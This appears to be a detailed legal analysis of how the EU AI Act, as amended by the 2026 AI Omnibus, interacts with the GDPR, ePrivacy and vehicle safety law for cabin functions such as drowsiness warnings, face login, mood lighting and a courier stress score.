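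| | Vehicles | Machinery |
|---|---|---|
| Must the Commission adopt new rules? | No | Yes |
| What must it do with the AI Act's requirements? | Take them into account | Ensure that the new rules reflect them |
| Which requirements? | Articles 8 to 15 | Articles 8 to 15, plus quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports |
| By when? | No date | The rules must apply by 2 August 2028 |

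Because there is no deadline, carmakers cannot tell when the requirements will arrive. In March 2025 the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) expected rules specific to the car industry. In July 2026 recital 27 of the AI Omnibus still described them as coming "in due course", and the Omnibus names no vehicle act that would introduce them. The Commission has announced one revision that could introduce them, the changes to the distraction warning due by July 2027, but that announcement did not include AI requirements.

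### Does the exemption cover the prohibitions?

Under Article 2(2), "only" the listed articles apply to a vehicle's safety components. Read literally, this is a full exemption from the rest of the Act, including the prohibitions in Article 5 and the duty in Article 50 to inform people about emotion recognition. It can also be read as a limited exemption that removes only the high-risk duties and leaves the prohibitions and the duty to inform in place.

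The wording supports a full exemption. When the legislators rewrote the sentence in 2026, they added several articles to the list, but not Article 5 or Article 50. Recital 42 describes the move as limiting the AI Act, for machinery, to the provisions in Article 2(2). The rules on real-world testing also support this reading, because Article 60, which covers tests of other high-risk systems, expressly preserves the prohibitions and Article 60a does not.

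The best argument for the limited exemption is that a full exemption would remove protections that vehicle law is not expected to replace. Vehicle rules are supposed to take over Articles 8 to 15, but nothing in Articles 107 or 109 would carry over a prohibition or the duty to inform. A full exemption would also let a company escape a ban by building the banned practice into a safety component.

"Only" cannot be entirely literal. Article 6(1) cannot be understood without the definitions of "AI system" and "safety component" in Article 3, which is not on the list. Recital 27 describes Section B systems as outside the Act's direct reach only "for most purposes". Article 111, which now applies to vehicles, exempts older high-risk systems but keeps Article 5 in force for them.

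Guidance from the European Commission and the law firm Squire Patton Boggs gives the limited exemption some support, but less than it first appears to. The Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) state that the prohibitions "apply to all AI systems", but that answer concerns systems already on the market before the prohibitions began, and does not discuss Section B. Squire Patton Boggs told car businesses that they already had to comply with the prohibitions "where relevant", without examining whether Article 2(2) exempts their safety components.

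The limited exemption is the better reading because it fits the purpose of Section B, which is to keep two sets of product-safety requirements from overlapping. A court that gave more weight to the wording could still decide otherwise. But the argument for a full exemption depends on one word, and a carmaker that relied on it would risk the Act's highest fines.

### Does the exemption already apply?

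Article 2(2) concerns systems "classified as high-risk" under Article 6(1), but Article 6(1) does not apply until 2 August 2028. One could argue that no vehicle system has that classification yet. Until then, the Article 2(2) exemption would have no effect, and the prohibitions and the duty to inform would cover every system in a car. This reading is logical, since a rule that does not yet apply can hardly classify anything, and it protects drivers until vehicle rules are in place.

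The opposite reading is that "classified" describes a type of system. Article 2 has applied since February 2025. Article 113, which sets the dates, uses the same phrase to say when the duties for these systems will begin, so the legislators evidently thought they could identify the systems before then. Article 60a already allows tests of high-risk systems in vehicles, and it would have had nothing to apply to for two years if no such systems existed.

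The text better supports the opposite reading. How much the choice of reading matters depends on the scope of the exemption. If the exemption is limited, the prohibitions and the duty to inform apply both before and after August 2028. If it is full, reading "classified" as a future event would have the strange result that carmakers must observe a ban until August 2028 and can then ignore it.

### Systems that are both safety component and emotion recognition

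Some systems are high-risk both as safety components and under Annex III. A car that checks whether the driver is panicking before it hands back control is one example, because it uses emotion recognition, which Annex III covers, to prevent a crash. A detector that warns drivers about road rage is another.

For products in Section A, under Article 43(3) as amended by the AI Omnibus, the provider follows the assessment procedure of the product law, and the Act's requirements become part of that assessment. Section B has no equivalent rule, so it is unclear whether the panic check has to meet the duties for emotion recognition.

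It would not have to if Article 2(2) takes precedence over Annex III. The best argument for this is that the legislators had no reason to write a coordinating rule for Section B. The Act and the product law both apply in Section A, so their procedures can conflict. In Section B, the product law applies instead of the Act's procedures. The Commission's slides in the Council document describe a proposed move of medical devices to Section B in similar terms. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems in those devices would follow the rules in the medical device laws, including those on AI.

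The other view is that both classifications count. Article 6(2) makes Annex III systems high-risk in addition to those under Article 6(1), so the panic check belongs to two classes, and Article 2(2) removes only the consequences of being a safety component. Squire Patton Boggs writes that the Act's provisions "might" apply directly to a vehicle system that also falls under Annex III. The solution for Section A also supports this view, since it spares the provider a second procedure without removing any of the requirements. It would be surprising if the same overlap in Section B removed all of them.

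The second view is more convincing, because type-approval authorities do not check for the risks that put emotion recognition on the Annex III list, such as unfair treatment of people whose faces the software misreads. Its drawback is that the carmaker would have to satisfy two sets of rules for one function, and the duties for emotion recognition begin in December 2027, possibly years before the vehicle rules take AI into account.

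The first view would also give carmakers a reason to seek high-risk status. Companies usually try to avoid having their systems classified as safety components, but here the classification would exempt an emotion recognition system from the Act's duties. A carmaker could advertise mood lighting as a way of calming aggressive drivers. This would be difficult under the European Commission's draft guidelines, because all the provider's materials are considered together rather than a single statement, though an honest safety claim would be harder to reject.

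### The four functions of the example car

| Function | Purpose test | Failure test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness warning | Passes | Unclear for a plain warning | High-risk from August 2028, but only the Article 2(2) list applies |
| Face login | Fails | Normally fails | Not a safety component |
| Mood-based lighting | Fails | Normally fails | Not a safety component, so the Act applies directly |
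| Stress score | Fails | Fails | Not a safety component, so the Act applies directly |

**Face login** is a convenience feature. If it misidentifies the driver, the seat and mirrors move to someone else's settings, which the driver will normally notice before setting off. The login would meet the failure test if an error could move the seat at motorway speed, but the carmaker can prevent this by blocking adjustments while the car is moving. It would also come closer to being a safety component if the car used it to load each driver's drowsiness baseline, because a wrong match could then delay a warning.

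Annex III probably does not cover the login either. The European Commission treats biometric verification, which confirms that people are who they claim to be, as neither prohibited nor high-risk. A family car that recognises which of three enrolled drivers is present without asking comes closer to identification. But Annex III lists only remote identification, which works without people's active involvement. Drivers who enrolled their own faces and sit down in front of the camera are probably actively involved.

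Mood-based lighting, like the toy that recommends music, is not a safety component. It would become one only if a fault could endanger people, for example by dazzling the driver at night. Article 2(2) therefore does not exempt it, and its maker will have to meet the full duties for emotion recognition. Far more of the AI Act will apply to the lighting than to a drowsiness alarm.

**The stress score** is not a safety component, although its supplier has the most to gain from that label. A safety component must fulfil a safety function for the product it belongs to. The score is a daily figure sent to an office, so it does nothing for the van while someone is driving it, and an error in it does not make the van more dangerous. A supplier could argue that it helps managers prevent accidents by showing which couriers are under strain, but that is not a safety function for the van. The score therefore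 falls outside Article 2(2), even if that article is read as a full exemption, and the workplace ban applies unless the ban's own safety exception does.

The answer could change if the carmaker built the score and the drowsiness warning as one inseparable system. Under the full exemption, the supplier might claim that the whole system is a safety component, so the score is exempt too. The Commission's draft guidelines do not address this claim. Article 6(1a) somewhat supports it, because it excludes only systems that serve "solely" non-safety purposes, and a combined system also has a safety purpose. The claim fails under the limited exemption, or if the duties for emotion recognition apply alongside vehicle law.

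## When cabin data are biometric or health data, and what makes processing them lawful

The GDPR has no exemption for safety components. A drowsiness warning that falls outside almost all of the AI Act still processes images of a person, so the controller needs a lawful basis. Article 9 GDPR sets stricter conditions for processing some cabin data, because they either identify the driver or concern the driver's health.

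### Two definitions of biometric data

Article 4(14) GDPR and Article 3(34) of the AI Act both define biometric data as personal data that result from specific technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and both give facial images and fingerprint data as examples. The GDPR also requires that the data "allow or confirm the unique identification" of the person. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act contained the same condition, but the final Act does not. Software can tell a scowl from a smile without identifying the person, so the condition would have excluded much of what the rules on emotion recognition are meant to cover.

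Recital 14 of the AI Act says that "biometric data" should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR definition, which gives a supplier a weak argument that the data must also allow or confirm unique identification. The same recital lists emotion recognition among the uses of biometric data, and a recital cannot restore a condition that the legislators left out of the article defining the term.

Article 9 GDPR covers biometric data only if a controller processes them to identify someone uniquely, so its scope is narrower than the GDPR's definition of biometric data. Data that could identify a person fall outside this part of Article 9 as long as nobody uses them for that purpose.

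An infrared camera takes a picture of the driver in the example car. From it, the drowsiness software measures the gap between the eyelids as 30 per cent of the normal opening. This figure is biometric under the AI Act because it is a measurement of the body obtained by technical means. It is not biometric under the GDPR because many other drivers have the same figure at the same moment, so it identifies nobody. The face login turns the same picture into a template used only to recognise this driver. That template is biometric under both laws and falls under Article 9 of the GDPR.

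| Data | Biometric under the AI Act? | Biometric under the GDPR? | Covered by Article 9 as biometric data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyelid opening | Yes | No | No |
| Full set of facial markers | Yes | Possibly | Only if used to recognise the driver |
| Face template | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pulse from the steering wheel | Yes | Normally not | No, but it may be health data |

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) made the same distinction in its guidelines on video devices, using the example of a shop that adapts its advertising to customers' apparent age and sex. If the system only sorts people into groups and creates no templates to recognise them, the biometric part of Article 9 does not apply. Mood-based lighting is much the same, since it sorts faces by expression.

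For some years it was less clear whether Article 9 covers a one-to-one check, in which the car only confirms that the driver is the person who enrolled. Spain's data protection authority generally treated such checks as outside the article until November 2023, when it reversed its position in guidance on systems that record working hours. The EDPB also considers them covered, so a carmaker should assume that a face login needs an Article 9 exception even if only one person has enrolled.

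A picture of a driver's face is personal data even if the car doesn't know who is driving, because other people can recognise the driver. Deleting the picture quickly doesn't avoid the GDPR, which counts both collection and erasure as processing. A car is also easy to link to a person. In a 2023 case between parts dealers and the truck maker Scania, the Court of Justice held that a vehicle identification number is personal data for anyone who can reasonably connect it with the vehicle's owner. A carmaker would therefore probably struggle to avoid the definitions of biometric and health data by arguing that the driver is unidentified. The same argument would otherwise help the maker of a mood function under the AI Act, whose definition of biometric data also requires personal data.

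### Tiredness and pulse as health data

Article 4(15) GDPR defines health data as personal data related to someone's physical or mental health that reveal information about their health status. Recital 35 includes information on a person's "physiological or biomedical state", whatever its source, which taken literally covers a yawn. Whether Article 9 applies that broadly depends mainly on Court of Justice case law on sensitive facts that can be inferred from ordinary data.

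The Court of Justice has read Article 9 of the GDPR broadly. In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), Lithuanian anti-corruption rules required an official to declare his partner's name, which the authority would then publish. The Court held that publishing the name counts as processing sensitive data, even though a name is not sensitive in itself, because a reader can deduce the official's sexual orientation from it. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that the data in a customer's online order for medicines sold only in pharmacies are health data, even though the customer might be buying them for someone else.

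In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the judgment that matters most for cabin cameras, the Court held that Article 9 applies whether or not the controller wants the sensitive information and whether or not it is correct. A supplier therefore cannot avoid the article by arguing that it never meant to learn about anyone's health, or that most of its system's warnings may be false. The Court added that when a company collects a mixed set of data without separating the sensitive items, Article 9's ban covers the whole set. If a carmaker copied a year of cabin clips to its servers and one showed an epileptic seizure, it would have to treat them all as sensitive or find a way to sort them first.

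None of these judgments concerned fatigue, and the data must still reveal something about health to count as health data. In 2015 the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, tried to draw a limit for apps and wearable devices. In its view, a single pulse reading that is not extreme, without the person's age or sex, does not allow conclusions about health, but the same readings collected over time can. This is a sensible limit for cars as well. A drowsiness estimate used for a minute and then deleted shows only that somebody was tired, as nearly everyone sometimes is, but a record of a driver nodding off at eleven every morning suggests a sleep disorder.

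The EDPB's guidelines on video devices support this reading, since they treat footage of someone wearing glasses or using a wheelchair as special category data only if the controller processes it to deduce something about health. But they predate the *Meta* judgment and are hard to reconcile with it, because under the judgment the controller's purpose does not matter. The safest option for a carmaker is to keep no history, which leaves little from which anyone could infer an illness.

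Heart sensors are more likely than eyelid tracking to produce health data because an irregular rhythm is itself a medical sign. If a steering wheel sensor checks for one, its output is health data from the first reading. Mood and stress readings relate most closely to mental health. A single "sad" label reveals little about a driver, but a month of them could indicate depression, and daily stress scoring is designed to create a record over time.

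### What the closed-loop rule forbids

Vehicle law adds a limit that does not depend on any of these definitions. Under Article 6(3) of the European Union's vehicle safety regulation, drowsiness and distraction warning systems may not continuously record or retain any data beyond what they need within the "closed-loop system". Third parties may not have access to the data "at any time", and the systems must delete the data immediately after processing.

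The regulation does not define "closed loop". In engineering, the term describes a system that feeds its output back to its input, and here it evidently means that the data stay within the circuit of sensor, software, warning and driver. This leaves some room to interpret when the data must be deleted. A drowsiness system needs the driver's baseline for the whole trip, and the European Commission's distraction annex allows the carmaker to adapt warnings to "previous events" and the driver's behaviour, which requires some memory. Deletion "immediately after processing" must therefore mean deletion once the warning function no longer needs the data. This reading does not require storing data between trips, because the annex gives the system up to a minute of driving to calibrate itself.

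A fleet manager may count as a third party under the vehicle safety regulation. Under the GDPR, a third party is anyone other than the person concerned, the controller, the processor and their staff, so an employer that is itself the controller would not be one. But the vehicle safety regulation does not refer to that definition for this purpose, and a loop that extends to an office is not closed. The rules on crash recorders in the same article support the strict reading, under which the fleet manager is a third party. Article 6(4) allows national authorities to receive anonymised recorder data for accident research, which shows that the legislators provided for disclosure where they wanted it. They provided for no disclosure of data from the warning systems, even with the driver's consent.

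A parcel company therefore may not receive drowsiness or distraction data from the compulsory systems in its vans. But the rule covers only those two systems. It does not mention the driver availability monitoring that automated cars need, and it does not cover a fatigue camera that a fleet adds later, because that camera is not the type-approved system. The carmaker could also run the stress score as separate software on the same camera and argue that the score's data never belonged to the warning system. This argument is plausible if the two programs share only the camera images, but weak if the score uses the drowsiness values. The strictest data rules apply to the systems that the law requires, while an optional system that may be far more intrusive is subject only to the GDPR and the AI Act.

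### What "biometric information" can mean

A recital of the vehicle safety regulation states that safety systems such as the warnings should function without "any kind of biometric information of drivers or passengers, including facial recognition". The European Parliament's summary of the regulation presents this as a requirement by using "shall" instead of "should". A recital cannot impose a requirement by itself, but the Commission has since put versions of this one, with different wording, into the binding rules for both warnings.

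For drowsiness, the European Commission's annex requires the system to work "in normal operation mode without the use of biometric information, including facial recognition", but does not define "biometric information". For distraction, the annex refers to "biometric personal data" and repeats the GDPR definition almost word for word, including the condition on unique identification. It allows the system to use cameras but not to identify the person.

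If "biometric information" had the AI Act's meaning, the drowsiness rules would exclude eyelid tracking from normal operation, even though the Commission lets carmakers use physiological measurements as a secondary source. The GDPR's meaning avoids that conflict. No EU law in force used the AI Act's broader meaning when the Commission adopted the drowsiness rules in April 2021, and even the AI Act proposal, made two days earlier, still tied biometric data to identification. The recital's words "any kind" support the broader meaning, but its only example is facial recognition, which identifies people.

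The drowsiness rule is also ambiguous because "function without" can mean either that the system must not use biometric information or only that it must be able to work without it. The ban on identification removes this ambiguity for distraction. For drowsiness, a carmaker could argue that the face login may load a driver's stored baseline as long as the warning also works for drivers the car does not recognise. That reading is possible, but a cautious approval authority might reject it, and the baseline would become a stored record of a named driver's fatigue. The car can avoid the problem by learning a new baseline on each trip.

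### A lawful basis for each function

When data fall under Article 9, the controller needs both an Article 9 exception and a lawful basis under Article 6, as the Court of Justice confirmed in *ZQ v Medizinischer Dienst* (2023).

The controller must be identified before a legal basis can be chosen. This is hard when a private owner drives and no data leave the car. The GDPR does not apply to the owner's purely personal use. The carmaker never sees the data, but it decided what the camera is for, and the Court held in a 2018 case about Jehovah's Witnesses that an organisation can be a controller without having access to the data. But recital 78 only encourages producers to design their products with data protection in mind, which suggests that making a product does not by itself make a company a controller. It is easier to identify a controller once data reach the carmaker's servers or a company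 runs the car, because then at least one company decides on the processing.

Article 6(1)(c) GDPR covers processing that a legal obligation requires. The vehicle safety regulation obliges the carmaker to fit both warnings. It also specifies the purpose of the processing and the storage and recipients of the data, as Article 6(3) envisages for this legal basis. A warning that processed no data would not meet the obligation, so it is a rather formal objection that the carmaker's duty is to equip the car, whereas the data come from somebody driving it later.

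This basis covers only necessary processing. A distraction warning has to follow the driver's gaze, but the law doesn't require eyelid tracking to detect drowsiness, so the carmaker would have to rely on legitimate interests under Article 6(1)(f) for the eyelid tracking. The carmaker must then have a legitimate interest, need the processing for it, and show that the driver's interests do not outweigh it. Preventing crashes is a strong interest, and immediate deletion keeps the intrusion small. The necessity test is harder to meet, because the carmaker must show that the camera detects tired drivers appreciably better than the steering sensor does. Drivers also have a right to object to processing on this basis, which the off switch partly provides for.

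If a court held that drowsiness estimates are health data, Article 9(2)(g) would be the natural exception. It permits processing for a substantial public interest on the basis of EU or national law that is proportionate and contains specific safeguards. In a 2021 case on Latvian penalty points, the Court accepted that road safety is an objective of general interest, but it did not allow Latvia to disclose drivers' points to anyone who asked. The closed-loop rule is the kind of safeguard the exception requires. However, the vehicle safety regulation does not expressly authorise the use of health data, so the argument may not succeed.

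If the driver loses consciousness and the car stops and calls for help, Articles 6(1)(d) and 9(2)(c) of the GDPR allow data processing to protect someone's life. The Article 9 exception applies only if the person cannot consent, as when the driver is unconscious.

Article 9 of the GDPR has no exception for performing a contract, so buying a car with face login does not make it lawful to process a driver's face template. In practice the controller needs explicit consent, which is freely given only if drivers can use a key or code instead without disadvantage.

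Driver recognition is hardest to justify for people who never enrolled. To check whether the person in the seat is an enrolled driver, the car has to compute a template of whoever sits there, including a mechanic or a friend who has borrowed it. The EDPB's guidelines on video devices discuss a hotel that scans arriving guests' faces to spot VIPs. The VIPs have agreed, but the system is unlawful unless all the other guests it scans have agreed too. The carmaker can avoid this problem by starting the comparison only when the driver presses a button. Carmakers seem to be moving towards more uses for such templates. Biometric Update's *Are we ready for biometric tachographs* describes US patent applications for facial "biometric keys" that would open the vehicle, authenticate the driver and load personal preferences.

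**Mood-based lighting.** In the *Meta* case, the Court required processing based on a contract to be "objectively indispensable" for a purpose integral to what the customer has agreed to receive. The purchase of a car would not meet that test, because the car can be driven without reading the driver's face, but a separate subscription to mood-based lighting might. Legitimate interests are also a poor basis, as the benefit is decorative. This leaves consent, with the function off until the driver turns it on. If the car stores mood labels, the consent should be explicit, because the labels may amount to health data.

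A parcel company that gives each courier a daily stress score could claim a legitimate interest in safe driving, but the score is hard to justify as necessary when the vans already warn tired drivers. The score is probably health data, so the company would also need an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR. Consent is rarely valid because couriers cannot easily refuse their employer.

| Function | Most likely basis in Article 6 | Article 9 exception |
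|---|---|---|
| Distraction warning | Legal obligation | Not needed |
| Drowsiness warning from steering data | Legal obligation | Probably not needed |
| Drowsiness warning from eyelids | Legitimate interests | Probably not needed if the car keeps no history |
| Face login | Consent | Explicit consent |
| Mood-based lighting | Consent | Explicit consent if the car keeps a history |
| Stress score | Doubtful | Probably needed, and hard to find |

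### The advice to keep data in the car

In its final guidelines on connected vehicles, adopted in March 2021, the EDPB mainly advises processing personal data inside the vehicle wherever possible, because drivers then keep control and fewer outsiders can misuse the data. If data must leave the vehicle, the carmaker should anonymise them first, or at least replace direct identifiers with codes.

Part of this approach comes from the French data protection authority, the CNIL, which distinguished three cases in its 2017 compliance pack for connected vehicles. The data stay in the vehicle, they leave it to provide a service, or they leave it and trigger an action in the car. The first case raises the fewest problems. In the example car, the warnings and the login fit the first case and the stress score fits the second. The lighting would fit the third if a remote server estimated the driver's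 mood.

The EDPB gives the most detailed advice on biometric access. It says the car should store the encrypted template locally and do the matching there, process the raw images in real time without ever storing them, and limit the number of login attempts. Error rates should suit the purpose, so a login that unlocks the car needs a stricter threshold than one that only adjusts the seat.

The guidelines' example of insurance priced by driving style is a middle way. The insurer should receive only a score, while the raw data stay in the car or with a separate technical provider. This protects drivers when the raw data are more sensitive than the score, as with a record of every journey. It protects a courier much less, because the single stress score that leaves the van is the information the courier would most want to keep from an employer.

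National authorities have published little on cabin cameras since then. The CNIL consulted in 2025 on a draft recommendation for connected vehicles, but it concerned location data. The 2021 guidelines are still the most specific advice on face and pulse data in cars, although the EDPB wrote them before the Court's judgments on inferred data and before the warnings became compulsory.

### Passengers and children

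A camera on the steering column films mainly the driver, but one near the mirror may film the whole cabin, and a microphone picks up everyone's voice. The European Commission's distraction annex therefore forbids reliance on the biometric data of any occupant. Other functions have no such rule. If the mood lighting averages the expressions of everyone in the car, the processing needs a lawful basis for each passenger, and the person who pressed "accept" on the dashboard cannot consent for another adult.

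The EDPB warns that information about data processing often reaches only the owner, and that consent is difficult to obtain from drivers and passengers who have no connection with the owner, as in a rented or borrowed car. A pop-up shown when the car is first started does not reach someone who gets into the back seat two years later. A cabin function that depends on consent should therefore ignore everyone who has not given it. In practice, this means restricting the camera's view or blanking out the other seats before any analysis starts.

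Children need even more protection. Under Article 6(1)(f), a controller relying on legitimate interests must give particular weight to a child's interests. The GDPR rule that lets young people consent for themselves from 16, or from a lower national limit of at least 13, covers only online services offered directly to them. For cabin functions, national law normally requires a parent to decide for a young child. A parent driving a neighbour's child to school probably cannot decide for that child.

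Euro NCAP rewards cars that detect a child left behind on the back seat, and radar can do this by sensing breathing. Legitimate interests are a convincing legal basis for this use, because the sensor protects the child's life, works without images and can delete the result when the door opens. The carmaker would need a new justification to use the same radar to estimate how restless the passengers were.

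### Reading data from the car as a device

A second law applies when somebody outside the car accesses the data. Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive (Directive 2002/58/EC), best known for cookie banners, requires the user's consent to store information on their "terminal equipment" or gain access to information stored there. Consent isn't needed if the sole purpose is to transmit a communication, or if the access is strictly necessary for an online service the user has expressly requested. The Court of Justice held in *Planet49* (2019) that the rule applies whether or not the information is personal data.

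The EDPB regards a connected car as terminal equipment, so Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive covers access to information stored in it. This rule is stricter than the GDPR because its exceptions do not include legitimate interests or legal obligations. A carmaker that wants to copy eyelid measurements to its servers to improve its software therefore needs consent. If the software measures eyelids and sounds an alarm without sending anything out, nobody gains access. The EDPB's later guidance on Article 5(3) confirms that the rule applies once the information is sent back over the network. Keeping data in the car therefore removes most of the ePrivacy problem and much of the GDPR one.

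The directive requires consent from the "subscriber or user". For a van, the parcel company is the subscriber because it has the contract for the mobile connection, and the courier is the user. VDA's demand that the company's agreement should suffice therefore has some support in the text. But that agreement would only cover access to the van as a device. The company would still need a lawful basis under the GDPR for processing the courier's personal data, and it cannot consent to that on the courier's behalf.

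### The proposal to amend the GDPR

The Commission's November 2025 package, a separate bill from the AI Omnibus, would change several of these rules but has not become law.

According to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws*, one change would add an exception to Article 9 of the GDPR, allowing the use of biometric data to verify a person's identity if the verification stays under that person's "sole control". Under the proposal's recitals, verification would qualify if only the person stores the template, or if the controller stores it in encrypted form and only the person has the key.

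The exception fits a template stored on the driver's own phone. A template stored in the car is harder to classify. The owner of a private car arguably has sole control of the template if the carmaker cannot read it remotely, but a courier driving an employer's van or a customer driving a rental car does not. The exception also covers only confirming a person's identity, so picking out one of three enrolled drivers in a family car may still require explicit consent.

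The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) welcomed this proposed exception on condition that the control remains with the individual, the law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*. According to another firm, Addleshaw Goddard, they also asked for a recital making clear that controllers should use less intrusive methods where reasonable. For adjusting a car seat, an obvious less intrusive method is a button marked with the driver's name.

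An earlier leaked version would have limited Article 9 to data that directly reveal a sensitive trait. According to Mondaq, the Commission dropped this limit before publication. ACEA and VDA are asking the legislators to restore it, which would reverse much of the Court's case law on inferred data.

The member states agreed their position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that they kept the GDPR's present definition of personal data and added safeguards to the provision on biometric verification. They would also drop the consent requirement for reading data from a device where this is necessary to provide a service, measure an audience or keep the device secure. These exceptions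 do not include road safety, the one ACEA wanted most. Device security concerns protection from attackers, so that exception would not cover a carmaker monitoring drivers for tiredness.

The European Parliament has not agreed a position on the Digital Omnibus bill. Its committees on industry and civil liberties share responsibility for the bill (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). The privacy group noyb analysed more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and ePrivacy for its *Ranking* (2026). The campaign group EDRi wants the Parliament to reject the bill altogether, although *The Digital Omnibus* (EDRi, 2026) welcomed the changes member states had made by March. On 7 December 2026 the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported that a split within the Parliament's largest group, the centre-right EPP, had paused the talks there.

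The Parliament and the Council can begin negotiating only once the Parliament has a position. A carmaker planning a face login for a 2027 model should therefore base it on explicit consent, keep the template in the car, and offer a key or code to everyone who declines.

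## The duties on emotion recognition in cars under both laws

Explicit consent may make the mood-based lighting lawful under the GDPR, but the carmaker must also comply with the AI Act. The lighting is an emotion recognition system under point 1(c) of Annex III, and Article 2(2) does not exempt it because it is not a safety component. The Act's duties for high-risk systems like this one apply from 2 December 2027. They do not apply to a system on sale by then until its maker significantly changes the design.

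Most of these duties have a counterpart in the GDPR. Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, an overview for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, attributes the friction between the two laws to the fact that the AI Act regulates product safety and adds a concern for individual rights, whereas the GDPR protects a fundamental right directly. The duties often fall on different companies, because most of the AI Act's duties apply to the provider before the sale, while the GDPR's apply to the controller.

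| AI Act | GDPR | How they relate |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Data protection impact assessment (Article 35) | Complement |
| Data governance (Articles 10 and 4a) | Data minimisation (Article 5), special category data (Article 9) | Conflict, largely resolved by Article 4a |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Records of processing (Article 30) | Partly duplicate |
| Logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Storage limitation (Article 5) | Conflict, avoidable by design |
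| Human oversight (Article 14) | Automated decisions (Article 22) | Complement |
| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | No compulsory equivalent | AI Act adds a duty |
| Public registration (Article 49) | No equivalent | AI Act adds a duty |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Data protection impact assessment (Article 35) | Largely duplicate, for few deployers |
| Notice of emotion recognition (Article 50(3)) | Information duties (Articles 13 and 14) | Largely duplicate |

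### Why the lighting cannot use the exemption

A carmaker cannot rely on the exemption in Article 6(3) for software that reads a driver's face and changes the coloured lights, even if the lights look harmless, because the software meets none of the article's four conditions. To be exempt, an Annex III system must pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already finished, detect patterns in earlier human decisions, or prepare an assessment.

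An emotion recognition system that profiles people is always high-risk under the AI Act, even if it otherwise fits an exemption. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the GDPR. The definition covers any automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their health, preferences or behaviour, and this includes estimating a driver's mood from a picture of their face. It does not require anyone to store the result, which weakens any argument by the carmaker that a label that disappears after two seconds is not a profile.

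On this reading, the exemption can hardly ever apply to emotion recognition, because these systems by definition evaluate people using their biometric data. That seems severe for a decorative function, but the exemption covers all of Annex III, and the legislators did not have to make it useful for every entry.

A carmaker that claims the exemption anyway has to document its reasons before the sale and register the system in the EU's public database. The Commission had proposed dropping the registration requirement. *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) objected that this would encourage providers to claim the exemption without critical analysis. The legislators kept the requirement but removed two items from the form: the summary of the provider's reasons and the list of countries where the system is on sale. The public can still see which condition a carmaker relies on, and authorities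 can request the full assessment.

### Two assessments of risk

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. The carmaker identifies what could go wrong in normal use and foreseeable misuse, estimates how serious it would be, takes measures to address it, and tests the system against metrics set in advance. For the lighting, the risks might include an abrupt colour change that distracts the driver at night, wrong labels for older faces, and a software update that starts using mood labels for advertising. The carmaker must also consider children if the camera can see the back seat. Once the cars are on the road, it updates the assessment with what it learns from them.

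Article 35 GDPR requires a controller to carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing likely to create a high risk for people. Data protection authorities usually expect one when a project meets two of nine criteria, which include scoring people, using new technology and processing data on a large scale. A carmaker that collects mood labels from thousands of cars meets all three. Its assessment must describe the processing, examine whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and safeguards. If a high risk remains, the carmaker must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing.

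The two assessments can share a list of risks and much of the evidence, but only the GDPR assessment covers whether the carmaker needs to read faces at all. A dial on the dashboard could also change the colour of the lights. The carmaker would answer that customers want lights that adjust by themselves. That may be enough to justify analysing a driver who has freely agreed, but it is a weak reason to analyse a passenger.

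If a privately owned car sends out no data, there may be no controller under the GDPR to carry out a data protection impact assessment, but the AI Act still requires the carmaker to manage the risks. The Act also requires a professional deployer, such as a taxi company, to use the information in the carmaker's instructions (for example, accuracy figures for different groups) when it prepares its own impact assessment.

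### Testing for bias with sensitive data

Article 10 of the AI Act requires training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The data must also suit the setting, so studio portraits of actors are a poor basis for software that reads faces under infrared light in a moving car. The GDPR requires controllers to collect no more personal data than they need. The two requirements conflict less than they appear to, because a developer whose model misreads people over 70 needs pictures of that age group.

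Checking whether the lighting misreads some ethnic groups more often is harder, because the developer must know which group each test face belongs to. Unlike data on age and sex, data on racial or ethnic origin are special category data under Article 9 GDPR.

The original AI Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias. The European Union has moved this permission to the new Article 4a and extended it, within limits, to deployers and to other AI systems. A provider has to meet six conditions:

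1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
2. Technical limits prevent reuse of the data, and strong security measures, including pseudonymisation, protect them.
3. Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
4. No other party receives the data or has access to them.
5. The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
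6. Its GDPR records explain why it strictly needed these data and why others would not have been enough.

The first condition means a developer has to consider artificial faces before using real ones. The fourth is awkward for the car industry because one company may build the camera, another train the model and a third sell the car. Whichever company runs the bias test has to keep the sensitive data to itself and share only the results.

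The Commission had proposed that processing only had to be "necessary". The EDPB and EDPS asked for "strictly necessary", and the final text uses those words. The two bodies also explain that Article 4a is a case of substantial public interest under Article 9(2)(g) GDPR, so the rest of the GDPR applies in full and data protection authorities supervise the testing. In a press release on the opinion, the EDPB (2026) gave ethnicity and health data as examples. Health data could also matter for the lighting system, for example to check whether it misreads people with facial paralysis.

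Article 4a already applies, so a carmaker can test its lighting now. According to recital 9 of the AI Omnibus, the article should help providers prepare for the high-risk duties.

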